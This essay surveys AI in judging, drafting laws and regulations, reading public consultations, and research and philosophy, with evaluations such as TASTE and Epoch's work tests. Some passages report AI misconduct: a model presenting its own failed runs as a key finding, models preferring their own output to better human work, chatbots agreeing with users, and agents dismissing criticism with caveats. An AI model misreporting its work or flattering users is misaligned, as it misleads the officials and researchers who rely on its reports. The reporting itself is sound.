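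Judges also differ from one another more than models do. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, researchers asked 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude to sentence offenders in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less, so with models an offender's sentence would depend less on who was assigned the case.

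A model can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it always gives five years when three would be right. This kind of error is harder to catch than inconsistency between judges, because when two judges sentence the same crime differently, someone is likely to ask which of them is wrong.

The models' consistency also seems to depend on clear law. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested AI judges on 15 real appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. At least one original judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model versions then acted as judge. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate typically won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between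 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Better arguments should win more often, because a judge whom nobody can persuade isn't giving the parties a hearing. But the order of the arguments also affected the decisions. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the two sides, the AI judges changed the winner in between 11% and 58% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, on its longer thinking setting, gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it saw no arguments, but swapping the order of the arguments reversed its decision in 18% of trials. An AI judge that never errs on a question with a settled answer can therefore still be unreliable on a hard one. Order may well affect human judges too, so these results don't show that the models are worse.

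The same seems to be true of open-textured words. A US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, once asked AI models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answers helpful, though the case was decided on other grounds. But *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of such a question could lead a model to a very different conclusion, and that models' interpretations matched people's only weakly to moderately.

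The case for consistency is therefore strongest where the law is clear. Much of the work there consists of bound decisions, for which an agency may not need a general-purpose model.

### If the departures are repairs

Posner and Saran lean towards the opposite reading. They argue, in a passage quoted by Norton and Rapoport (a bankruptcy judge and a law professor), that the apparent weakness of human judges is really a strength, because judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also note that GPT-4o decided like the law students. Hardly anybody thinks students make better judges than professionals, so on this view GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals.

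The comparison with students is clever but inconclusive. Experienced judges may depart from precedent more readily than students because they have better judgement, or because students lose marks for departing from it and judges don't. Someone can also be a better judge than a student overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality.

The data fit this reading only in part. If departures repair bad outcomes, they should cluster where the law's result is harsh. The damages cap fits, since it leaves an injured person with less than the injury cost, and many judges did ignore it. But ignoring it makes the defendant pay more than the law allows, and the legislature had presumably considered victims when it set the cap. The 61 judges also showed no detectable tendency to favour the more sympathetic party, so they do not seem to have been adjusting their decisions to the parties.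 In the war crimes appeal, the difference between the defendants was designed to be legally irrelevant, so it is hard to see what bad outcome the judges were repairing.

None of these experiments measured whether the judges' outcomes were better. Researchers could test this by asking people who don't know the law to say which result is fairer, without telling them who made each decision. The judges also did not explain their departures, which is a more direct problem for the idea of repair. In Riggs v. Palmer, the court stated its reason for not letting a murderer inherit, so later courts could adopt or reject the principle, which they cannot do when a judge leaves out the motive.

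Judges can also soften a bad rule without breaking it. Norton says that when the law compels a decision that will set a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may then rule orally instead of publishing an opinion, add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. She often warns lawyers beforehand that they might do better to settle. The experiments recorded only the ruling, so they would have missed most of this.

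Katz and Zamir's finding suggests a practical use for rigid models. An agency could run each case twice, with the model told once to follow the law and once to do justice, and send the case to a person if the answers differed. The tenant who was a day late would then get a human decision, while most ordinary renewals would not need one. This would help with hard cases that the paperwork doesn't reveal, provided the model's idea of justice is close enough to people's, which is uncertain. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes experiments in which people sometimes waived their contractual rights or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and treated strict enforcement as both morally and legally right.

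### Letting readers choose the better opinion

Eugene Volokh proposed a way to assess AI judges without settling which reading is right. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that people should in principle accept software as a judge if it regularly beats human judges in opinion-writing competitions and is secure against hacking, even though its opinions would not come from human judgement. He finds it hard to see why anyone should prefer judges whose work has proved worse. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) describes the idea as a legal version of the Turing test, in which a panel of people decides whether the computer's opinions are at least as good as a judge's.

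The test suits hard cases because it doesn't require a known correct answer. A panel could read two opinions on one of Suttle and Lillis's split appeals and say which was more convincing, even though nobody could say which side should have won. The test also lets the panel decide how much departures matter. Panelists who think a good judge would have forgiven the late tenant can vote for the opinion in the tenant's favor.

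But a skilled writer can produce a persuasive opinion for either side. A model whose decision depends on which side's argument comes first could write two excellent opinions with opposite results, and win the competition with both. The organisers could guard against this by testing whether the model reaches the same result when the order changes. The panel would also have to know the case file to notice what an opinion leaves out, which would make the test much more expensive.

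Written opinions tend to give what Posner calls the official story of the law. He argues that models learn from this story, and so reproduce the language of judging without the unstated considerations that drive judges' decisions. A panel of experts may then prefer the model's opinion because it sounds the way opinions are supposed to sound. Posner finds that AI opinions can already be hard to tell from human ones.

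*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) argues that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would be undesirable, because its predictions would come from correlations among things such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Posner has a similar worry, that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. An appeal court can correct bad reasons, whether a person or a model wrote them, but not a motive that was never stated. The war crimes experiment makes this worry less persuasive as a reason to prefer human judges, since the judges' stated reasons left out the one factor that had a detectable effect on their decisions.

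Ori Katz, co-author of the study on law and justice, would evaluate AI decisions on persuasiveness, accuracy, consistency, bias and sensitivity. This seems wiser than relying on persuasiveness alone, because a persuasive model can still fail on any of the other measures.

### Drafts for real judges

Some judges already use AI to write parts of their rulings. *"Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes how an English judge named Birss asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the summary into a judgment. Birss already knew the answer and had been about to write the paragraph himself, so checking it took almost no time. Checking takes much longer when the judge has not yet worked out the answer, as is likely when software drafts the whole ruling from a file the judge has not read.

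In February 2026, Los Angeles County's main trial court began a test that gave about six civil judges access to Learned Hand, software that summarises hundreds of pages of filings and drafts tentative rulings, according to KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026). The software can also use samples of a judge's own style. Judges in California often publish a tentative ruling before a hearing so that the lawyers can argue against it. Tentative rulings are a sensible place to try AI drafting because the side about to lose has a strong reason to look for mistakes.

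Learned Hand combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, LAist reports. Its founder, Shlomo Klapper, told reporters that it draws on a limited set of verified legal sources rather than the open internet, and that judges click on options instead of writing prompts, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. The company, rather than the judge, therefore writes most of the instructions. This matters because instructions strongly affected the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments. Klapper also says that generating text is easy and that most of the cost comes from checking it.

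Riverside County is running a smaller trial under a $10,000 agreement. The Almanac reports that its staff attorneys, who normally help judges with research, mainly use the tool to draft memos on civil and probate cases. Brazil and China are also bringing AI into their courts, and *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2026) compares their approaches with the American one.

The company says it tests the product for accuracy and bias, but as of late May 2026 it had published no results. The Los Angeles court's presiding judge, Sergio Tapia, says the tool will not affect the independence or impartiality of decisions. Checking his claim would require data such as how often and how carefully judges changed the drafts, and how often appeal courts reversed their rulings compared with those of judges who did not use the tool.

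The drafts might also unintentionally change how judges decide. If judges depart from the law partly by instinct, as their silence about the war crimes defendant suggests, a draft that already applies the rule could stop many of these departures, because the judge would have to notice that the result was unfair, reject the draft and write a new one. Having fewer departures would be an improvement if they mostly reflect bias, but a loss if they mostly correct unfair results.

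The tool could soon be used in cases with higher stakes. According to Abusive Discretion, the Los Angeles contract, worth about $314,000, includes a plan to assess it for criminal, family and probate cases. Custody disputes require the kind of balancing that the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments did not do.

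## Drafting laws and reading public consultations

Judges and agencies apply existing rules. People who make new rules have no single correct answer to aim for, but they read and write a great deal, and AI now does some of this work at nearly every stage. For example, officials in a city that wants to stop rental scooters from blocking its pavements must define the problem, gather evidence, choose a policy, draft the text, check it against existing law, consult the public and justify the result.

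### From a problem to a rule

A city where scooters block the pavements may have too many scooters or too few places to park them, and its rule will depend largely on which explanation it accepts. Governments mostly leave people to define the problem and use AI to find examples of it. McQue reports in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* that Virginia's governor ordered state agencies to scan their regulations with software from a start-up, Vulcan Technologies, and find text they could streamline. The governor had already decided that Virginia had too much regulation and wanted to cut it by a third.

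AI helps more with gathering evidence. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator, used language models to look at how other states protect the personal data they hold. This led her to a California law, then to a digital rights group, and eventually to a bill of her own. City staff in Washington state have used ChatGPT to summarise court cases, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). A congressional subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses and help write questions for a hearing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), although congressional staff say the tools occasionally invent bills. As in legal research, it is harder to notice what the tools leave out, such as a good witness. The Library of Congress has asked for an extra $5.4 million to build its own system for this work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund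 AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026).

A model can also list policies for the scooters, such as a cap on numbers, marked parking bays or fines for riders. Choosing among them is the legislative judgement that Zamboni would leave to elected institutions. Cary Coglianese, a law professor whom McQue interviewed, doubts that language models can supply the analysis that makes a law effective and fair, because they only predict plausible words. That reason looks weaker now that models trained to predict words prove theorems. Better reasoning may not fix the problem Priestley raises, which is that legislators often want support for a proposal they have already chosen and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

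AI can write the whole document at the drafting step. One Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he uses Microsoft's Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Ryan Calo, another law professor, worries that models trained on old laws will make new laws more like past ones. He also says that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation, so AI does not always replace an expert.

Software can then check the draft. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an Italian project that compares bills with the parliament's drafting standards. Checking a bill against the rest of the law is harder where the law is not online. In Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026), Michelle Daley, who heads the Commonwealth's association of legislative drafters, says that Caribbean laws are often not online, so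 AI has to use news stories that mention them instead. Translating a draft into code can also expose gaps like the one in the British Nationality Act.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyse public comments, according to a summary in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill. According to the campaign group Public Citizen, a planned American tool called SweetREX could pick regulations to eliminate, draft the notices, analyse the comments and write the final rule, and each agency would decide how much human approval to require.

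### Sorting 50,000 responses

In 2025 the British government used Consult, a tool its own staff had developed, to sort submissions to a review of the water industry. The government says, as Stokel-Walker reports, that Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. It estimates that using the tool widely could save 75,000 days of work a year.

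Officials would have needed about 830 hours to do the job at one minute per response, and 83 hours even at six seconds, so the saving is large on almost any assumption. The experts spent 22 hours checking, which is less than two seconds per response, so they cannot have reread everything and must have relied on samples or on the themes themselves.

These figures measure speed and cost, not accuracy. To check that, officials could have two analysts sort the same random sample of responses without seeing the tool's labels. If the analysts agree with each other on 80% of the responses and the tool agrees with each of them on 78%, the tool is nearly as good as a third analyst. Comparing the tool with a single analyst would be misleading, because people also disagree about the main point of a rambling letter.

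A tool can pass this test and still lose the most important response. Suppose 3,000 people complain about their water bills and one engineer explains that the proposed inspections would miss a common type of pipe. The tool could correctly file the engineer's letter under "maintenance", and the minister might never hear of it. Sorting by theme works well for finding out what worries people, but a consultation should also show whether the rule will work, and one letter can be more useful for that than thousands of others. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still have to check whether the themes are accurate. They would also have to look for letters that a theme does not adequately describe.

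Even before AI, officials did not always read every comment. According to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, US agencies frequently pay contractors to read and summarise comments, agencies largely settle a rule before they consult, and industry groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for later lawsuits. Where this is true, an agency may not lose much by replacing the contractor's summary with a machine's.

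AI's ability to read consultation responses quickly may matter less if AI also makes them easy to write. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, notes that a tool for objecting to British planning applications already exists. A campaign could generate 10,000 objections in different words, and a count of themes would then no longer measure public opinion. The Italian Senate already uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters. But an amendment has to come from a senator, whereas anyone can reply to a consultation under any number of names unless the government checks identities.

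Officials can learn what people think by sorting their responses, but not what they could agree on. To address this second problem, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, the Habermas Machine, to write group statements for people who disagreed. In the scooter example, a similar model might suggest "Riders should park where they block nobody." Riders and wheelchair users could both endorse this statement, partly because it leaves open who will pay for the parking bays. Their agreement would therefore be good evidence that they accept the wording, but weaker evidence that they have settled the policy.

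### Repairing bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives has an Office of Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers turn members' ideas into bills. In August 2026 several outlets reported that these lawyers now take longer to fix a bill written by AI than to write one themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, traces the story to Owen Dahlkamp of Politico, who interviewed eight current and former officials with experience of the office. The comparison came from one of Dahlkamp's unnamed sources, who had advised the office on AI and said it spends "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than it would need to start from scratch.

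That is an informed person's impression, though some headlines made it sound like a measurement. It is plausible, however. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, gave Politico the example of whether money should take the form of a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. A deduction reduces a person's taxable income, while a credit reduces the tax itself. For someone who pays 22% on their last dollar of income, a $1,000 deduction is worth $220 and a $1,000 credit is worth up to $1,000. If an aide asks a chatbot for "tax relief for home insulation", the chatbot may pick one of these forms, and the aide may not realise there was a choice.

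Drafters used to settle policy choices before writing a bill. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, first questioned staff about their choices and the alternatives, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026). A chatbot's bill arrives with finished text but some choices unmade, so the lawyer has to work out from the text what the member wants. The practice of writing text first predates AI. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax committee began to require legislative text before it debated a proposal. TaxProf Blog suggests that AI could restore part of the old method if staff used it to discuss the policy step by step instead of asking for a whole bill at once.

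The office was already busy. Its head, Warren Burke, testified in March 2026 that it had prepared 30,494 bills in the previous Congress, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It received 72% more requests for legislation in 2025 than in 2023, according to Gizmodo. The office has hired many more lawyers, but its lawyers' average experience has fallen by 22% since the Congress that began in 2019, and 58% of them have served for less than ten years. Newer lawyers may find it especially hard to spot flaws in a draft that reads well.

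Some AI-generated text gets into the public record without anyone reading it properly. Wilkins (2026) reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that Representative Anna Paulina Luna used Claude to write language for the annual defence bill and accidentally left the chatbot's advice in the public version.

### When a draft saves time

A machine's draft saves time only if prompting, checking and repairing it together take less time than doing the work unaided. The British and American cases probably fall on opposite sides of this line. The figures below are invented, but they show how that can happen:

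| Hours of human work | Sorting 5,000 responses | Drafting a tax bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting up or prompting | 3 | 0.5 |
| Checking | 10 | 5 |
| Repairing | 4 | 6 |
| Total with AI | 17 | 11.5 |
| Total without AI | 83 | 10 |

The officials who sort responses can check a sample, because a few misfiled letters barely change the overall findings, but the lawyer has to check every line of the bill, because one wrong cross-reference can change who gets the money. Fixing an error in the bill also takes longer than correcting the words. If the draft contains a deduction but the member wanted a credit, the lawyer has to learn this from the member and then rewrite every clause that depends on it.

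With better models, AI could save time on this bill. If they cut repair to one hour, the total would fall to 6.5 hours and the lawyer would save 3.5. Prompting and checking alone take 5.5 hours, so the saving could not exceed 4.5 hours unless checking became quicker. Repair time also depends on who writes the prompt. A drafter who knows that the member wants a credit can say so in the prompt and avoid most of the repair, so the complaints from Congress are weak evidence about what AI could do when the office's own lawyers use it.

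In Congress, AI drafting often saves time for one group and adds work for another. An aide who would have struggled for a week to write a bill can now send the lawyers a draft after half an hour. This is much better for the aide, even if the lawyers spend longer on the draft than they would have spent on a one-page description of the idea. Aides and outside groups also have a reason to send more drafts, since each one takes them so little work. AI drafting could therefore increase the total work of making laws even though everyone who uses it finds it helpful.

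### A rule in twenty minutes

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 staff how to write regulations with its version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica, which revealed the plan in January 2026, reports that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, told a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for review by the White House's regulatory office, in 30 days.

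Speed matters because complex federal rules can take months or years to write, and a sound safety rule protects nobody until it is in force. Zerzan also said that the department did not need perfect or even very good rules, only "good enough" ones. That standard is sensible for updating the address on a form, but not for the rules the department writes to prevent gas pipeline explosions.

Critics think the plan misjudges what takes time. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that under US law an agency must usually publish a proposal, consider public comments and issue a final rule with a detailed justification. A court can strike the rule down as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave reasons that contradict its own evidence. Drafting a rule quickly saves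 no time if a court strikes it down two years later.

An agency gives its reasons for a rule in the text that introduces and explains it, and officials can discover while writing it that their reasons don't hold up. The presenter at the demonstration reportedly dismissed much of this text as "word salad". If Gemini writes a convincing justification for whatever rule officials choose, they may not discover the problem until somebody sues. Ascher thinks there are reasonable arguments that an agency breaks the law if it merely proofreads a model's reasoning, though no court has tested them yet. Confirming that reasoning independently might take about as much human work as writing a rule the ordinary way, which would remove most of the saving.

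The presenter at the demonstration wanted to show that Gemini could do nearly all the writing. Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation, so it apparently contained only the explanation.

The department also has fewer people to do the checking. It has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, since Donald Trump returned to office. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes a wider pattern of the administration turning to AI to do more with less. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Stokel-Walker that agencies may use AI but should not prioritize speed so heavily, because errors are not always obvious once AI text is part of a process.

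By January 2026 the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished. Its later AI policy is more cautious than Zerzan was. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) now says that a qualified and responsible employee must review and validate AI results used in any final action document. The policy is dated August 2026, but its effective date in July has "XX" in place of the day.

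The policy also requires the department to delete prompts and outputs after seven days, unless they count as official records, which staff must save elsewhere. Outsiders may therefore struggle to learn which rules, if any, began as Gemini drafts, or how much the reviewers changed. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a similar concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

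### A city's ordinances and a casino tax

The best record of what happens when officials rely on AI drafts comes from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia. For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), reporter Steven Hsieh obtained 1,974 ChatGPT sessions from the city manager, Lee Spell. In December 2025 Spell gave ChatGPT another Georgia county's proposed rules on data centres and asked it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute, and in March the council passed the ordinance 3–0.

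Parts of the ordinance did not fit the city. It referred to a Heavy Industrial zoning district that Kingsland's code reportedly does not have, according to Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*. It also let the city manager approve alternative cooling systems, a power that Kingsland normally gives to its planning commission or council. A narrow program could have caught the first mistake by comparing the draft with a list of the city's districts. The second is harder to catch automatically because a council may lawfully give its manager more power, so somebody had to notice that this council had not discussed doing so.

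In May the council rescinded the ordinance after the head of a local environmental group told Spell that Georgia law required a public hearing, which the council had not held. Spell told Transformer that the law may not have required one, since the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. Either way, the missing hearing was a procedural failure that even perfect drafting would not have prevented.

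Spell also says that every ordinance gets human review. This seems to be true of an October 2025 ordinance on preventing dirty water from flowing back into the mains. ChatGPT wrote it from a one-sentence request, and the city's water superintendent read it before the council approved it. He later told Transformer that he did not recognise its $50 inspection fee, and that a $25 annual charge should have been a one-time charge. Spell was using a free account, which limits the choice of models, so a stronger model might have avoided some of these mistakes. But any model would have needed someone to specify that the city wanted to charge the $25 only once.

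In Estonia, a member of the public built an AI tool for finding errors in legislation, and it flagged a flaw that let online casinos avoid tax. Stokel-Walker puts the lost revenue at about €2 million a month. The prime minister, Kristen Michal, has since encouraged parliament to consider using such tools. Stokel-Walker mentions the episode only briefly and does not say how many false alarms the tool raised, so it is hard to tell how good the tool was.

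The tool could have raised many false alarms and still been worth using. If a lawyer who costs €100 an hour needs half an hour to dismiss each one, 1,000 false alarms would cost €50,000, which is less than a day's lost casino tax. When AI checks a human draft, the lawyer has to review only the passages it flags. An error it misses leaves parliament no worse off, unless the drafters start to rely on the tool and read their own work less carefully.

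## Philosophy and policy questions without precedent

The hardest questions for AI are ones like whether a government should ever give legal rights to software, or how countries should divide the resources of the Moon. They are hard because there are few past decisions to learn from, experts disagree about the answers, and no procedure can show who is right. By contrast, a lawyer can read a tax law and confirm that it lets casinos avoid tax. A narrow system would have almost nothing to train on for these questions, whereas a general-purpose model can at least draw on its broader training data. Even then, readers might not recognise an excellent answer if the model gave one.

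### Answers a computer can check

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows the value of a reliable check. AI proved it in November 2026. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). With a proof like this, people only need to check that the theorem in the file is the one they wanted to prove.

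Such a check also helps developers train models. They can have a model attempt thousands of proofs and reward the ones that pass, without asking a mathematician to grade them.

Philosophers can use this kind of check for only part of their work. For example, they have proved that several attractive principles about how large a population should be cannot all be true. A computer could verify that proof line by line, but that wouldn't show which principle to give up. Policy questions also have parts that people can check, such as what a scheme would cost, but the difficulty lies in the remaining parts.

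### Judging which research is worth doing

Few tests of AI cover philosophy or unprecedented policy, so much of the evidence about models' judgement comes from scientific research, where researchers also have to choose between options before anyone knows which will succeed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models favour the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

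The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose it 77% of the time. Because the test is small, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Three newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Wang reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that Astra scored below chance and the other two scored near chance.

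Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When the team showed them examples of researchers' choices, the models often learned which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of what made a proposal good. An AI adviser trained on a minister's past decisions could similarly learn the minister's habits instead of what makes a decision good.

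The researchers agreed with each other much less often than the 77% suggests. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, and overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Agreement rose to 68% only among judgements that a researcher still held with strong confidence after the discussion, and rose further when the team also required a large gap between the scores.

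A reader commenting on *TASTE* doubted that the test allowed enough resources for a considered opinion. Researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes each, which supports the objection. But more time would not have removed every disagreement. Misreadings, which a careful reader can avoid, accounted for 17% of disagreements. Experiments might eventually settle another 23%, which came from different expectations about the facts, such as how widely a technique would work. They could not settle a further 21%, in which researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently.

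The result applies only partly to philosophy and policy. The filtering removed most of the disputes that divided experts, which are the ones where a government most needs advice. The models' failure on the clearer cases is therefore a bad sign. However, the test measures agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong. On the unfiltered questions, there may not have been a human standard to match.

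*IdeaTaste* (2026) replaces the panel with a whole research community, scoring models' proposals against the papers researchers later publish. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing, AI agents fell well short of human researchers' taste. They were better at finding the general directions a community works on than at turning these into the concrete approaches it pursued. This method does not depend on ten people's opinions, but it measures what researchers chose to do, which may not be what they should have done. An equivalent test for policy would reward a model for predicting which laws governments pass, even when those laws are bad.

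### Carrying the work through

Epoch AI has tested models on whole pieces of its own work, from designing graphics to planning research, and graded them by the standard it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October 2026 round with an average of 65% of the required points. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement.

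GPT-6 Astra showed poor judgement in a pilot experiment when it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A policy adviser would make the same kind of mistake by sending out a survey with a broken link and taking the lack of responses to mean that the public doesn't care.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on a model to review its own advice. The best average score in that round was 65%, by GPT-6.2 Astra. About a month later, Claude Fable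 5.2 averaged 82%. If the two rounds are comparable, this improvement makes the failures weak evidence of a lasting limit.

These weaknesses probably matter more in policy than they did at Epoch. Epoch's staff caught the mistakes because they do this work and know what a good result looks like. A minister reading a memo on a technology nobody has used before may not notice that the model stopped at its first idea. Still, an adviser can be useful without meeting the employee standard, as long as somebody competent has time to correct the memo.

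The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of AI agents on less familiar questions. Researchers gave the agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. When criticized, they added caveats and carried on, as many officials will have seen human advisers do. The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the versions they were judging and may have preferred their own approach.

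Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a larger, 12-week experiment in which 936 AI agents each led a study on a theme that people had chosen. In blind comparisons, the agents' studies scored higher than recent human papers for rigour and clarity, but lower for novelty and significance. The researchers judged that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or way of posing a problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. This gap is more worrying for policy advice than a few coding errors would be, because a question without precedent often needs a new concept before anyone can answer it well.

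The evidence closest to policy comes from economics. At the University of Zurich, David Yanagizawa-Drott's AI agents use public data to estimate what past policies did, such as how Switzerland's ban on second homes affected construction. He and a colleague had an AI verifier check 1,000 of the resulting papers, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?* All of them had errors, and 842 had at least one severe error. In a separate check of 100 papers that leading economics journals had accepted, one in ten had a grave error. The two checks used different methods, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But the agents were studying policies that governments had already tried. An untried policy has no results to analyse, and a verifier would have much less to check.

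### Sounding like a philosopher

Two experiments come closer to philosophy, and the models did well in both. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser published *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*. They trained GPT-3 further on the writings of the philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, readers tried to pick out Dennett's answer from a set that also included four from the model. Experts on Dennett's work chose correctly about 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, but the researchers had expected the experts to do far better.

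In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They report that Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's.

In the Dennett test, the right answer was the one Dennett wrote. The test measured how well a model could imitate a philosopher whose views were already in its training data, and nobody had to decide whether those views were true. If Dennett was wrong about consciousness, a perfect imitation would be wrong too. The model also did not have to work out a new philosophical position, as Dennett had done.

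The comparison with The Ethicist measured readers' opinions of the advice. Those opinions matter if the aim is to help somebody decide whether to tell a friend about an affair, since people are unlikely to follow advice they distrust. But readers can be wrong about which advice is correct, and fluent writing may sway them. The dilemmas in such a column are also mostly old ones about family, money and honesty, and a model's training data contains a great deal about them.

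A philosopher makes progress by giving others a reason to change their minds that holds up against their objections, for example by finding a distinction that everyone had missed. A better test might therefore be to show specialists a model's new argument and check a year later whether any of them had withdrawn a claim because of it. This test would also be imperfect, because specialists can change their minds for bad reasons. Baig and colleagues mention a step in this direction, a 2026 dataset by Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and others in which experts rate the quality of arguments, rather than the writer's style, on conceptual questions that have no accessible right answer.

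AI could also help without having the final word. A philosopher who works on AI safety suggested to Dai that obedient assistants could map out every serious position on a question, the objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Philosophers now spend whole careers on small parts of such a map. Dai answered that the map grows exponentially. If every argument gets three replies, the eighth round alone contains 6,561 of them, so somebody must judge which lines are worth following. People who have read the same arguments also reach different conclusions, and Dai expects many to be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion for them.

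An experiment in economic theory suggests that this judgement is still hard to automate. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw in a paper but does not yet reliably replace the person who works out where the flaw might be, Hindustan Times reports.

### Whether philosophy can keep pace

In 2019 Dai argued that AI would probably create dangers before it could give good advice about them. Dai has since debated the philosopher William MacAskill about whether people can change that order. Dai thinks that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades, at least one major risk will probably remain unacceptably high. These risks include AI that does what its users want but gradually leads them to mistaken values.

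MacAskill also supports slowing down, but thinks the first few months of extra time are worth the most. He suggests that going from six months to a year would help at least as much as going from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to achieve. He would also put more effort into the problems directly. Developers could train models on philosophical questions and build the software needed to apply them, so that AI became useful for this work months earlier. Others could make sure that people used AI on these questions and that leaders listened to the results.

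Such effort matters because, as Dai pointed out to Shah, the market pays more for technical ability than for philosophy. This may change if unsolved philosophical questions start to hold up products. For example, a company whose AI agents negotiate for customers will need to decide how the agents should respond to threats, which is partly a philosophical question. But the company would gain from an answer that satisfies its customers, whether or not the answer is right.

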